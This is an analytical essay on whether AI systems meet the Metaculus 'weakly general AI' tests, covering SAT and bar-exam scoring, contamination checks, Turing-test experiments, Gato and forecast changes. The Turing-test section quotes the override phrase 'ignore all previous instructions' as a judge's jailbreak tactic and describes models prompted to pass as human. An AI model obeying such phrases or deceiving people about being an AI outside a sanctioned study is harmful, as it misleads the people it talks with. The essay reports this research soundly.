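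These scores are easy to misread, as a comparison in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) shows.

GPT-4o answered 47 of 54 questions correctly on an SAT practice test, or 87.0%, which the paper describes as slightly lower than GPT-4's 87.5%. But the 87.5% is GPT-4's score of 700 divided by the maximum of 800. Because the scale starts at 200, this method would give 25% to a student with the lowest possible score. GPT-4 actually answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, which is close to the paper's figure only by coincidence.

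The practice test came in two modules, like the current digital SAT. On the real exam, a student's results on the first module determine whether the second is harder or easier. College Board's *SAT School Day Understanding Scores* (2025) says scoring also depends on which questions the student got right, so 87% correct doesn't correspond to a single scaled score. The Metaculus criterion specifies an exam from about 2015 to 2020, and none of these published tests met the criterion as written.

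### The bar exam and its comparison groups

OpenAI's most famous exam result was GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that this estimate seemed to compare GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February. Many of them are retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below the usual candidate.

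| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last row matters most for the claim that it performs like a lawyer, because people who fail the exam can't practise law. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded, so even the 298 is uncertain.

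The SAT criterion is less vulnerable to this problem because it specifies students as the comparison group. But a high percentile among 17-year-olds is a modest result for a machine that people might want to compare with engineers.

### Looking for leaked questions

OpenAI checked for contamination by searching the training data for pieces of each exam question. It removed spaces and symbols from both, then picked three random 50-character strings from the question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, the question counted as contaminated.

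The check works well for near-exact copies. Suppose a question is 250 characters long and the copy online differs by one character in the middle. About a quarter of the possible strings include that character, so the chance that all three do, and the check misses the copy, is under 2%. But if someone has changed a character every 40 characters, every string includes a change and the check always misses the copy. It would therefore miss a reworded or translated question too. The check can also raise false alarms, because it ignores the answers and because a matching passage may come with a new question.

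GPT-4 didn't consistently do better on contaminated questions. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, it got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others. On the multiple-choice part of an English literature exam, it got 76% of the contaminated questions right and 60% of the others. If it had simply memorised the contaminated questions, it should have done better on them in the LSAT too. But contaminated questions may also differ in difficulty from the others, so these comparisons can't rule out memorisation.

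Metaculus originally required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, a limit it later dropped. Checking this would have required a much bigger search. Someone would have had to compare the whole training set with every SAT ever published, including copies on tutoring sites, and decide how to count fragments. The four leaked questions in OpenAI's test made up 7% of an exam paper, and it isn't obvious whether a hundred such fragments count as seven exams or none. Only the developer could run the search, and OpenAI declined to disclose how it had built GPT-4's training data. It did say it had added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, which the Metaculus criterion allows.

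A simpler check is whether the test was written after the model was released. *AgentMath* (2025) started from two models released in July and September 2024 and tested the resulting systems on competition exams from February 2025. The paper claims that this rules out any contamination, but it only rules out the exams having been in the original models' training data. Material added in later training needs its own check.

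Researchers can also alter the questions. *ReverseMath* (2026) moves the original answer into the question and has the system find something the original question supplied. For example, "Five tickets cost $12 each. What is the total?" could become "Five tickets cost $60 in total. What does each one cost?" Having memorised "60" would not help a model answer the new question.

### Newly set papers

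The clearest recent evidence from a school-leaving exam is in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025). Researchers digitised all 46 questions within two hours of the exam's release in November 2025, then tested 24 models on them. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family got full marks in some set-ups, and models from several other companies came close, so the best scores were far above anything like a 75th-percentile threshold. The models generally did better with text than with images, and geometry was their weakest area.

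*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, including two from 2026. 

The developers gave models a screenshot of each complete problem from the 2025 Math Kangaroo contest, including the text, pictures and answer options. This is close to the Metaculus image condition, although a screenshot of one problem is simpler than a full exam page. The developers have also had to search for harder material. One of their collections, Apex, includes only problems that four leading models each failed on all four attempts.

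A new SAT paper rules out copied answers, but not practice on the same kinds of question. College Board uses the same question types in every SAT to give all students a fair chance to show what they know, so students can prepare with old papers. A student might work through ten practice exams, while a language model may have been trained on every one on the web.

### Why a good score means more for a student

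People who are good at one kind of schoolwork tend to be good at others. In the College Board's 2015 figures, students who reported an A+ average had mean scores of 617 in mathematics and 592 in critical reading, while those who reported a C average had means of 412 and 407. An admissions officer who sees only a student's mathematics score can therefore reasonably guess how well the student reads.

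College Board also reports that a student who scores 530 in mathematics has a 75% chance of getting at least a C in a related first-semester college course. That prediction is based on students, who use many abilities in the course that the exam doesn't test directly, such as remembering last month's lectures and noticing when they are lost. A machine with the same score may lack some of these abilities, and nobody has tested how well the score predicts college results for a large group of machines.

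GPT-4's other exam results show how badly the usual correlations can fail. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, but got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high school students take. That put it somewhere between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. A person with that GRE score would be very unlikely to do so poorly on the literature exam.

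GPT-4's mathematics results were uneven too. On the AMC 10, a contest for students up to tenth grade, it got 5 of 25 questions right, the average result of guessing among five options. On the AMC 12, the harder contest for older students, it got 10 of 25. With so few questions, the difference could be luck, and contest entrants are stronger than the average SAT taker. But nearly all students who score 700 on SAT math would do better than chance on the AMC 10.

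*GPT takes the SAT* (2024) assumes that the same things are difficult for machines and students. It treats GPT-4 as a student whose ability never changes and gives it SAT mathematics sections from different years. GPT-4's scaled scores rose over time from a 2008 baseline, especially after the exam's format changed, and the paper concludes that the SAT had become easier. It then uses the result to estimate how much students' real performance had changed. But GPT-4's scores could also have risen because the newer format suited a language model better, or because its training data contained more material like the newer exams. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

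### Is the skill real?

Even if a high SAT score doesn't predict a machine's broader abilities, a defender of the exam can still argue that a system that solves unfamiliar SAT problems can do school mathematics.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' scores on a popular benchmark, GSM8K, came partly from memorising its problems. They commissioned about a thousand new word problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so their skill carried over to problems they couldn't have seen.

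In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) added a detail to maths problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. A student who did that would seem not to have understood the question, even if all the arithmetic was right. Every model tested did worse on the altered problems. The score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by about 65 percentage points from over 80%, while OpenAI's o1-preview lost much less. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview's smaller drop suggests that the problem was already shrinking.

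Later models have gone well beyond school exams. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rated Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as state of the art at grinding out answers to medium-hard high school contest problems, with much more room for improvement on proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the best model was getting six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right. Recall of old exam papers can't explain these results, so these models have real mathematical skill. But the SAT was a poor guide to how far each model's skill extended. GPT-4 scored 700 on the math section while doing no better than chance on the AMC 10.

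## Has a machine passed the conversation test?

In a controlled 2025 experiment, people chatted with GPT-4.5 and another person at the same time, then said which one was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. With judges like these, GPT-4.5 would very probably have won the Loebner Prize silver medal, the standard the Metaculus criterion refers to. But the judges were students and online workers who had time for about four questions, and Metaculus administrators expect judges who know what to look for.

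### Turing's game and the silver medal

Turing's 1950 proposal was based on a game for people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the game as one in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and a man pretending to be her, and has to work out which is which. Turing suggested giving a machine the man's part. In the version that later became standard, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

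Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. People have often turned this into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. *Who are you?* points out that Turing gave these figures as a prediction, not as part of the test. The 30% mark is considerably lower than the 50% error rate expected from judges who can't tell the machine from a human at all.

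The Loebner Prize set its silver medal at one half. Hugh Loebner launched the contest in 1990, and the most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year. The silver medal, worth $25,000, was for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* reconstructs the format of the 2018 final from archived pages:

- Four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds.
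- In each round, a judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person by instant message.
- A program that fooled half the judges would win silver.

No program ever passed the Loebner Prize's conversation test. Elbot, the 2008 winner, fooled three of twelve judges in five-minute chats, three short of half. Judging by its transcripts, Mitsuku, the 2018 winner, was nowhere near passing. In September 2021, after the contest had ended, five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and their median forecast was July 2031. A month later Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because nobody was left to award the medal.

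The question about weakly general AI avoids this problem because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver. The administrators expect well-informed judges because judges in past contests used Winograd schemas. General-purpose models can now solve those, so a well-informed judge today would have to try something else.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In most tests of language models before 2025, a judge talked to a single partner and guessed whether it was a person. *Who are you?* describes the largest of these tests, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a language model. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against a model.

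In a two-party game, a judge can do badly by calling almost everyone human. Jones and Bergen (2026) removed this possibility in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge talked to a person and a machine side by side, knowing that exactly one was human, and could compare the machine with a real person instead of with a vague idea of how people write. Judges had spotted older language models more than 90% of the time in this format.

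The experiment, which circulated in 2025 before its peer-reviewed publication in May 2026, worked as follows:

1. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.
2. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.
3. The interrogator saw two chat windows and could write to both witnesses for up to five minutes, one message at a time.
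4. The interrogator then chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

The machine witness was one of four systems. Two were leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they had guessed at random, every system would have won half the time, and the experiment would not have tested imitation.

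The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the instructions given to human players and some recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

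| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Each figure is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine, rather than the person, as the human. GPT-4o was not given the persona prompt, so its low score is weak evidence of what it could do. In an earlier two-party test, GPT-4o with a persona convinced 77% of judges that it was human.

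A perfect imitation of people should score 50%, and GPT-4.5 scored well above that. Taken literally, this score means the interrogators could tell it from a person but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

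Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, some of them because it didn't resemble the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

### Does the persona prompt spoil the result?

GPT-4.5 scored 36% with the basic prompt and 73% with another, which raises the question of whether the researchers, rather than the model, did the hard part. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. But they accept that the failures with the basic prompt are significant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models could seem human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

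Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this more directly. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that their human participants received and asked it to write the imitator's prompt. They used that prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The games took place in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail because it had presumably been trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

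The model passed. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. So by 2026 at least one model could write its own instructions for seeming human. The sample was small, though, so judges might still be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger experiment.

### Longer conversations

The five-minute games in the first experiment left little time for questioning, and the median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another study with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models used the persona prompt.

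LLaMa gives the fairest comparison between the two time limits, because both studies used the same model, the same kind of prompt and participants from the same site. Its score fell from 65% to 56% with the longer limit. Longer conversations may have helped the interrogators somewhat, but with about 150 games in each study, the drop could easily be chance.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than a round of the Loebner final. But the judges asked a median of only five questions, and each judge was also answering someone else's questions in the same session, so the extra time didn't make the test much harder for a machine.

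Passing is still harder in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. The Metaculus criterion doesn't require speech, so this result doesn't count against a pass.

### What the judges asked about

Turing expected interrogators to ask about subjects such as chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's first experiment, only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. The conversation test is the one meant to sample a broad range of abilities, but a machine that passes by making small talk hasn't shown much of that range.

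The popular questions were also poor at exposing machines. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models have so much writing on these subjects to imitate. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the model's prompt. Few people did either, so those who did may simply have been better judges.

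The Finnish judges erred most often when they relied on style. *Cultural Competence in Context* scores each approach from −1 (every judgment wrong) to 1 (every judgment right). Judgments based on language scored −0.35. Many judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but the model could produce both. Judgments based on the known limits of language models scored 0.29, the best of the five approaches, but there were only 24 such judgments.

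### How many judges does "reliably" require?

The criterion says that a system must "reliably" pass, and a single final with four judges can't show that. Suppose that every judge is merely guessing. If $n$ judges each choose between a person and a machine, the chance that the machine fools at least $m$ of them is

$$P=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}$$

If a machine fools three-quarters of its judges, this chance shrinks quickly as the number of judges grows:

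| Judges | Judges fooled | Chance of doing this well if all are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% |
| 12 | 9 | 7% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% |
| 40 | 30 | 0.1% |

Researchers usually want the chance of getting a result by luck to be below 5% before they conclude that the true rate is above 50%. Four judges are too few to meet that standard, because a machine with a true rate of 50% would still fool all four about 6% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games, which is too many to attribute to luck.

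However, a true rate above 50% is an odd thing to demand, because it requires the machine to be more convincing than real people. The silver medal required only two judges out of four. If the machine fools each judge with probability $p$, independently of the others, it wins silver with probability

$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3$$

A perfect imitator, with $p=0.5$, would win only 69% of the time. With judges like Jones and Bergen's, GPT-5 would win about 81% of the time and GPT-4.5 about 94%, which fits most people's idea of "reliably".

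The same formula suggests how much the judges matter. ELIZA fooled 23% of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, so it would win silver in about 23% of four-judge finals. If all four finalists were as good as ELIZA, at least one would win in about 65% of contests. From 2010 to 2018, the Loebner Prize gave its judges 25 minutes a round and never awarded the silver medal, although the programs were probably no worse than ELIZA. So its judges were almost certainly harder to fool. They may have questioned the programs more skilfully, or been helped by judging before ChatGPT, when a clumsy answer was still a sign of a machine.

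### What a well-informed judge could try

Commercial AI assistants have several weaknesses that a judge could exploit, because their developers trained them to be helpful and harmless rather than to pass as people.

Refusals are probably the most obvious sign that a witness is an AI assistant. If a judge asks for a cruel joke about a celebrity, a person might tell one, call the request stupid, or change the subject. An assistant is likely to decline politely and offer something kinder. A persona prompt can change the tone of the refusal but may not remove it. Still, asking witnesses to say taboo things didn't help the Prolific participants much. They did it more often than the undergraduates and were still fooled more often. A judge who planned a whole series of such requests might do better. A developer could also remove the refusals for the test, although it might not want to release that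 version of the model.

A language model's speed is easier to disguise. It can write a careful paragraph in a few seconds, so Jones and Bergen delayed each reply according to the length of the messages.

Excess knowledge is harder to hide. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. Most people would have no idea, so a program that gives the exact figure reveals that it is a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were especially accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. A machine can learn to say "no idea", but its ignorance also has to be consistent over a long conversation. If it can't do simple percentages in the third minute, it shouldn't solve a probability puzzle in the twentieth. Worswick remarked that the humanlike answer about Norway is neither intelligent nor useful. This part of the test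 therefore rewards a machine for hiding the abilities that the other three tests measure.

Specialist judges can also ask about their own lives. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Asking about human experience failed in San Diego, but the climbers knew what a real answer sounded like.

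### Met in 2025, or still the hardest test?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* (May 2023) rated the conversation test the hardest of the four. Its author said that even an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot in two minutes, and found it hard to imagine a machine winning silver by July 2024. A commenter suggested that AI might fully automate its own research first. Forecasters on Metaculus were less sceptical. The question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with a community forecast of 60%.

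Within two years of the post, GPT-4.5 had beaten real people at convincing ordinary judges that they were talking to a human, and nobody had fully automated AI research. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted GPT-4.5 as having met the Loebner-type test. That reading is reasonable, since the criterion doesn't specify who the judges should be. The post was right that judges can adapt, but Jones and Bergen's participants mostly didn't. They got no feedback between rounds and no extra pay for correct answers.

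On the administrators' reading, the question is still open, because Jones and Bergen left tests with experts in AI or psychology to future work. Some evidence suggests that experts wouldn't do much better. In all three of the San Diego studies, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the rest. But using a chatbot every day is different from practising telling one from a person, and the Loebner judges' record suggests that skilled judges may be much harder to fool. A test with 40 skilled judges, for 25 minutes each, would cost little compared with training a model and would be far more informative than another thousand games with casual players.

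Forecasters also seem to think that no machine has passed the harder version yet. In October 2025, months after the first San Diego results, the median community forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which concerns a two-hour version, was 10 May 2029.

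## Has one unified system passed all four tests?

No one appears to have published results for a single AI system on all four tests, and Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 October 2026. Different systems have passed each test or come fairly close. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate to pass all four, but most of the evidence that it could comes from other tests. A panel would also have to decide whether Astra and the software around it count as "unified".

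### What "unified" excludes

The clause in the Metaculus question sets two conditions. The system should be able to explain what it is doing if someone interrupts it during a test, and it has to be "a single system applicable to many problems", not a set of specialised parts. Four possible designs show how these conditions apply.

A network that uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every test easily meets the construction condition, because nobody can cut out the part that plays the game. But it may still fail the behaviour condition. It could learn to write text when given an SAT problem and to press buttons when given an Atari screen, without learning to describe the screen in words.

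A language model that calls tools is harder to classify. If it uses a calculator or saves notes, the tool does a small part of the task, and the model decides when to use it and can explain why. If the tool is a program already trained on Montezuma's Revenge, the model only switches it on, and the skill belongs to the specialised program. A model that can write software might also build its own reinforcement-learning program and train it for 100 hours to play the game. That program would be specialised, but no engineer would have combined it with the model, and the model could build similar programs for other games. A panel could reasonably decide either way on whether this counts as one unified system. It may never have to decide, because the published learning programs generally took longer than 100 hours.

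Some products use a router, a program that reads each request and passes it to one of several models. If the router only chooses between a cheap general model and an expensive one, it doesn't make the system any less general. If it sends screenshots to a game-playing program and pronoun puzzles to a model fine-tuned on them, the product is just a collection of separate programs. The interruption test helps distinguish these cases. If someone asks in the middle of a game why the explorer jumped, and the router sends the question to a model that hasn't seen the game, that model can only guess unless it also gets a record of the play. Another check is to remove the router and see whether any one of the models passes all four tests.

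Finally, a developer could make four copies of a model and fine-tune each for a different test. The copies would share a design and an origin, but they would be four systems because training would have given them different weights. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish between using one network design for many tasks and using one network with the same weights for all of them, and note that sharing only the design is much more common. DQN, for example, learned a separate set of weights for each Atari game. A single copy fine-tuned on all four tests together would satisfy the question's wording, as critics of the question have objected, but no developer seems to have tried this.

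Giving a model different prompts for different tests is a much milder form of specialisation, because the weights stay the same. GPT-4.5 needed its persona prompt, which told it to pose as an introverted 19-year-old, to do well in conversation, but it does not need that prompt for algebra. People also get different instructions for an exam and a video game.

The harness, the software surrounding the model, matters more than the prompt. Astra's results in ARC Prize's tests depended heavily on the harness, so a panel would have to decide how much of it counts as part of the system. Using one harness for all four tests would avoid most of that dispute. A harness with special code for finding ladders or tracking rooms in Montezuma's Revenge would start to look like one of the specialised parts that the clause excludes.

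### Gato

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It worked as follows:

1. Convert all the data into sequences of tokens, the small units that language models process. A token could be a fragment of a word, a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a button press or the force on a robot's joint.
2. Train one network to predict the next token wherever that token is text or an action.
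3. To start a game or robot task, show the network part of a successful demonstration, so that it can tell which task to do.
4. Carry out the action it predicts, add the new screen or sensor readings to the sequence, and repeat.

Gato learned by imitation. For the games and simulated robots, DeepMind mostly recorded specialised programs as each learned a single task by trial and error, then trained Gato on their more successful attempts. These recordings and other control data made up about 85% of the training mix, and text and images made up the rest. The network had only 1.2 billion parameters (weights) because it had to run fast enough to control a real robot.

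Reed and colleagues scored each of the 604 control tasks on a scale from 0% for random actions to 100% for the specialised program that Gato had imitated. Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 of them. It averaged 31% on Atari, one of its weakest areas, and 93% on a set of simple grid-based tasks that involve following written instructions. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, and more than doubled the human score on 11.

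Training on many kinds of task seems to have hurt Gato's performance at this size. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone, it beat the average human on 44. In the other seven, the programs it imitated had also scored below the human average. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better, but they had kept it small so that it could control the robot.

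Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 23 games. Imitation would also have been a poor way to meet the Metaculus criterion, because a network can copy a route to the key only after another program has found one. The specialised programs trained for 200 million steps on each game, so most of the learning would have happened outside the 100-hour limit.

Gato's short memory was another obstacle. The model could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image could take up more than 100 of them. In some games it therefore had access to only the last few screens, too few for exploring a large pyramid like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. Reed and colleagues describe its conversational replies as often superficial or factually wrong, and they chose the published examples by hand. They didn't test it on Winograd schemas or exam papers.

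So Gato met the construction condition about as well as any system could, but it was far from passing the four tests. Its skills also don't always support each other. The researchers left the game Boxing out of a smaller version's training, then taught that network the game from demonstrations. The earlier training didn't help, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. They think this is because Boxing looks so different from the other data.

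With the robot arm, by contrast, Gato's earlier training helped. Gato had been trained on many examples of stacking a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting the blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

### Language models that play games

More recent general-purpose systems have mostly been language models that developers or enthusiasts later connected to games. In 2025 GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, about seven days of play, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had taken more than 15 days. A few months before, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still been competing to finish the game at all. Pokémon battles pause until the player chooses a move, so the game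 tests planning and memory far more than timing.

Astra's run through Portal added movement in three dimensions. CozyBlaze, who built the set-up, linked the run to a goal OpenAI described in 2016 of a single agent that could solve many different games. Tom's Hardware quotes him calling the run "a small glimpse of that original vision becoming real".

These models fit the behaviour condition better than Gato did. A language model can write down what it sees and plans before choosing an action, so it can answer a question about the game from the same record it uses to play. Gato could write text or press buttons, but its published results don't show it discussing a game while playing.

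In April 2026 the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his co-workers still thought general game-playing was a long way off. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that a language model facing an unfamiliar game will meet "almost certain failure". They also argue that even a small change in a game's design can defeat a program that was superhuman at the original. Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September is strong evidence against a broad reading of the first claim. But those games are small, turn-based puzzles, and Togelius was also talking about games picked at random from a shop, including open-ended ones with no clear way to win.

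### A scorecard

The table lists the first result for each test that someone could reasonably present as a pass, as of 26 October 2026.

| Test | First claimed pass | System | Condition in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | October 2018 | RND, trained on this game | Took about 9,100 hours instead of 100, and usually missed two rooms |
| Winograd schemas | November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | Scored 90.1% on the original set but 79.1% on the more robust WinoGrande |
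| SAT mathematics | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Received the questions as text instead of page images |
| Conversation | 2025 | GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | Faced students and online workers for five minutes, not well-informed judges |

Montezuma's Revenge comes first in the table because specialised programs explored most of the pyramid years before any machine did well in a conversation test, though those programs couldn't read exam questions. People now usually describe the game as the last test left because general-purpose models learned to talk and do school mathematics first. If only general-purpose models count, the first claimed pass on the game moves from 2018 to September 2026, the date of the reported Astra video.

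The Winograd date moves too, to January 2025 at the latest, when general-purpose models were scoring above 90% on the original sentences.

### Mollick's three out of four

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote on X that AI had met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News, he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The outlet added that independent confirmation of these results varied and advised readers to check the original evaluations.

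Mollick lists three different systems, but the question requires a single one. GPT-3 also fell short of the Winograd threshold, narrowly on the original sentences and by more on WinoGrande. RoBERTa or Unicorn would have been a better choice for that test, but neither could hold a conversation.

In Mollick's defence, the three models are successive products of one company, and a newer model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities. GPT-4.5 would very probably have scored above 600 on SAT mathematics and above 90% on the original Winograd sentences. Read this way, the claim is that GPT-4.5 alone could pass three of the tests, which is plausible but inferred from other models' results. Outsiders can't easily check it because OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5.

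*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a January 2025 blog post, combined systems even more freely. It said the question seemed "resolved in spirit" in 2020, thanks mainly to GPT-3 and Agent57. Together they showed that machines could do a surprising range of things, with GPT-3 handling text and Agent57 handling Atari games. But neither could do the other's job, so the pair does not meet the requirement for a unified system. The post acknowledged that this requirement kept the question open.

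### Does any 2026 model have results on all four?

Apparently, no unified system has passed all four tests. The closest Astra comes to a direct result is the Montezuma's Revenge video, which doesn't show whether the run met all the conditions. The headline results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, come from newer benchmarks and include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

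Astra should have no trouble with the SAT, since it solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, which is far harder than school algebra, and reads screenshots well enough to play Portal. Winograd schemas should be no harder for it, since much weaker models got more than 95% of the original sentences right.

The conversation test is less certain. GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 both did well against ordinary judges, but Astra is a separately trained model, and no result from well-informed judges is available for any of the three. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at imitating people, especially if its developer has trained it to behave like an assistant.

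Some older models have been tested directly on more of the four tests. GPT-4o did well on an SAT practice test, but it fooled few interrogators in the three-party conversation test without a persona and scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so it did not pass all four. GPT-5 has good results on rough substitutes for some of the tests, such as Pokémon Red in place of Montezuma's Revenge, and models in its family got full marks on the 2026 Korean mathematics exam. A panel that followed the tests' exact wording couldn't accept either the game or the exam as a substitute.

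Two of Astra's missing results would be easy to obtain. The WinoGrande test has 1,767 short questions, and an SAT mathematics section has fewer than 60. Running both would take a few days at most. The most likely reason the results are missing is that a high score would surprise no one, though this is a guess.

OpenAI could also help settle the question without publishing scores, because the rules accept a "confident credible statement" from the developer. Its description of Astra as the "world's most intelligent and aligned model" doesn't address the four criteria. If OpenAI said that Astra could meet all four, forecasters would at least have a definite claim to accept or dispute.

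### How the forecast moved

The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Copies of the question page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), show how it changed:

| Date of copy | Community median | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | about 23 months |
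| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | about 24 months |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | about 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

The median forecast had once been even earlier, at 18 October 2025, when someone opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. Between the end of 2024 and March 2026, the median moved 16 months later in about 15 months, so the forecast arrival of weakly general AI stayed roughly two years away.

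AI improved during this period. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the general trend in a later post from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Why did the date recede?

Much of the delay may simply reflect the passing of time. Suppose a forecast gave probability $p$ to dates that have now gone by, and the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who has learned nothing else removes those dates and scales up the rest. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the old forecast gave to the event happening by date $t$, the new median is the date at which

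$$F(t)=p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

Around the end of 2024, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of the event by 10 September 2025. Once that day had passed, the new median should have been the date when the old forecast reached 62.5%. The old forecast reached 50% in December 2026 and 75% in October 2029. A straight line between those dates reaches 62.5% in May 2028, but the true date was probably earlier, because forecasts of this kind usually assign less probability to each later year.

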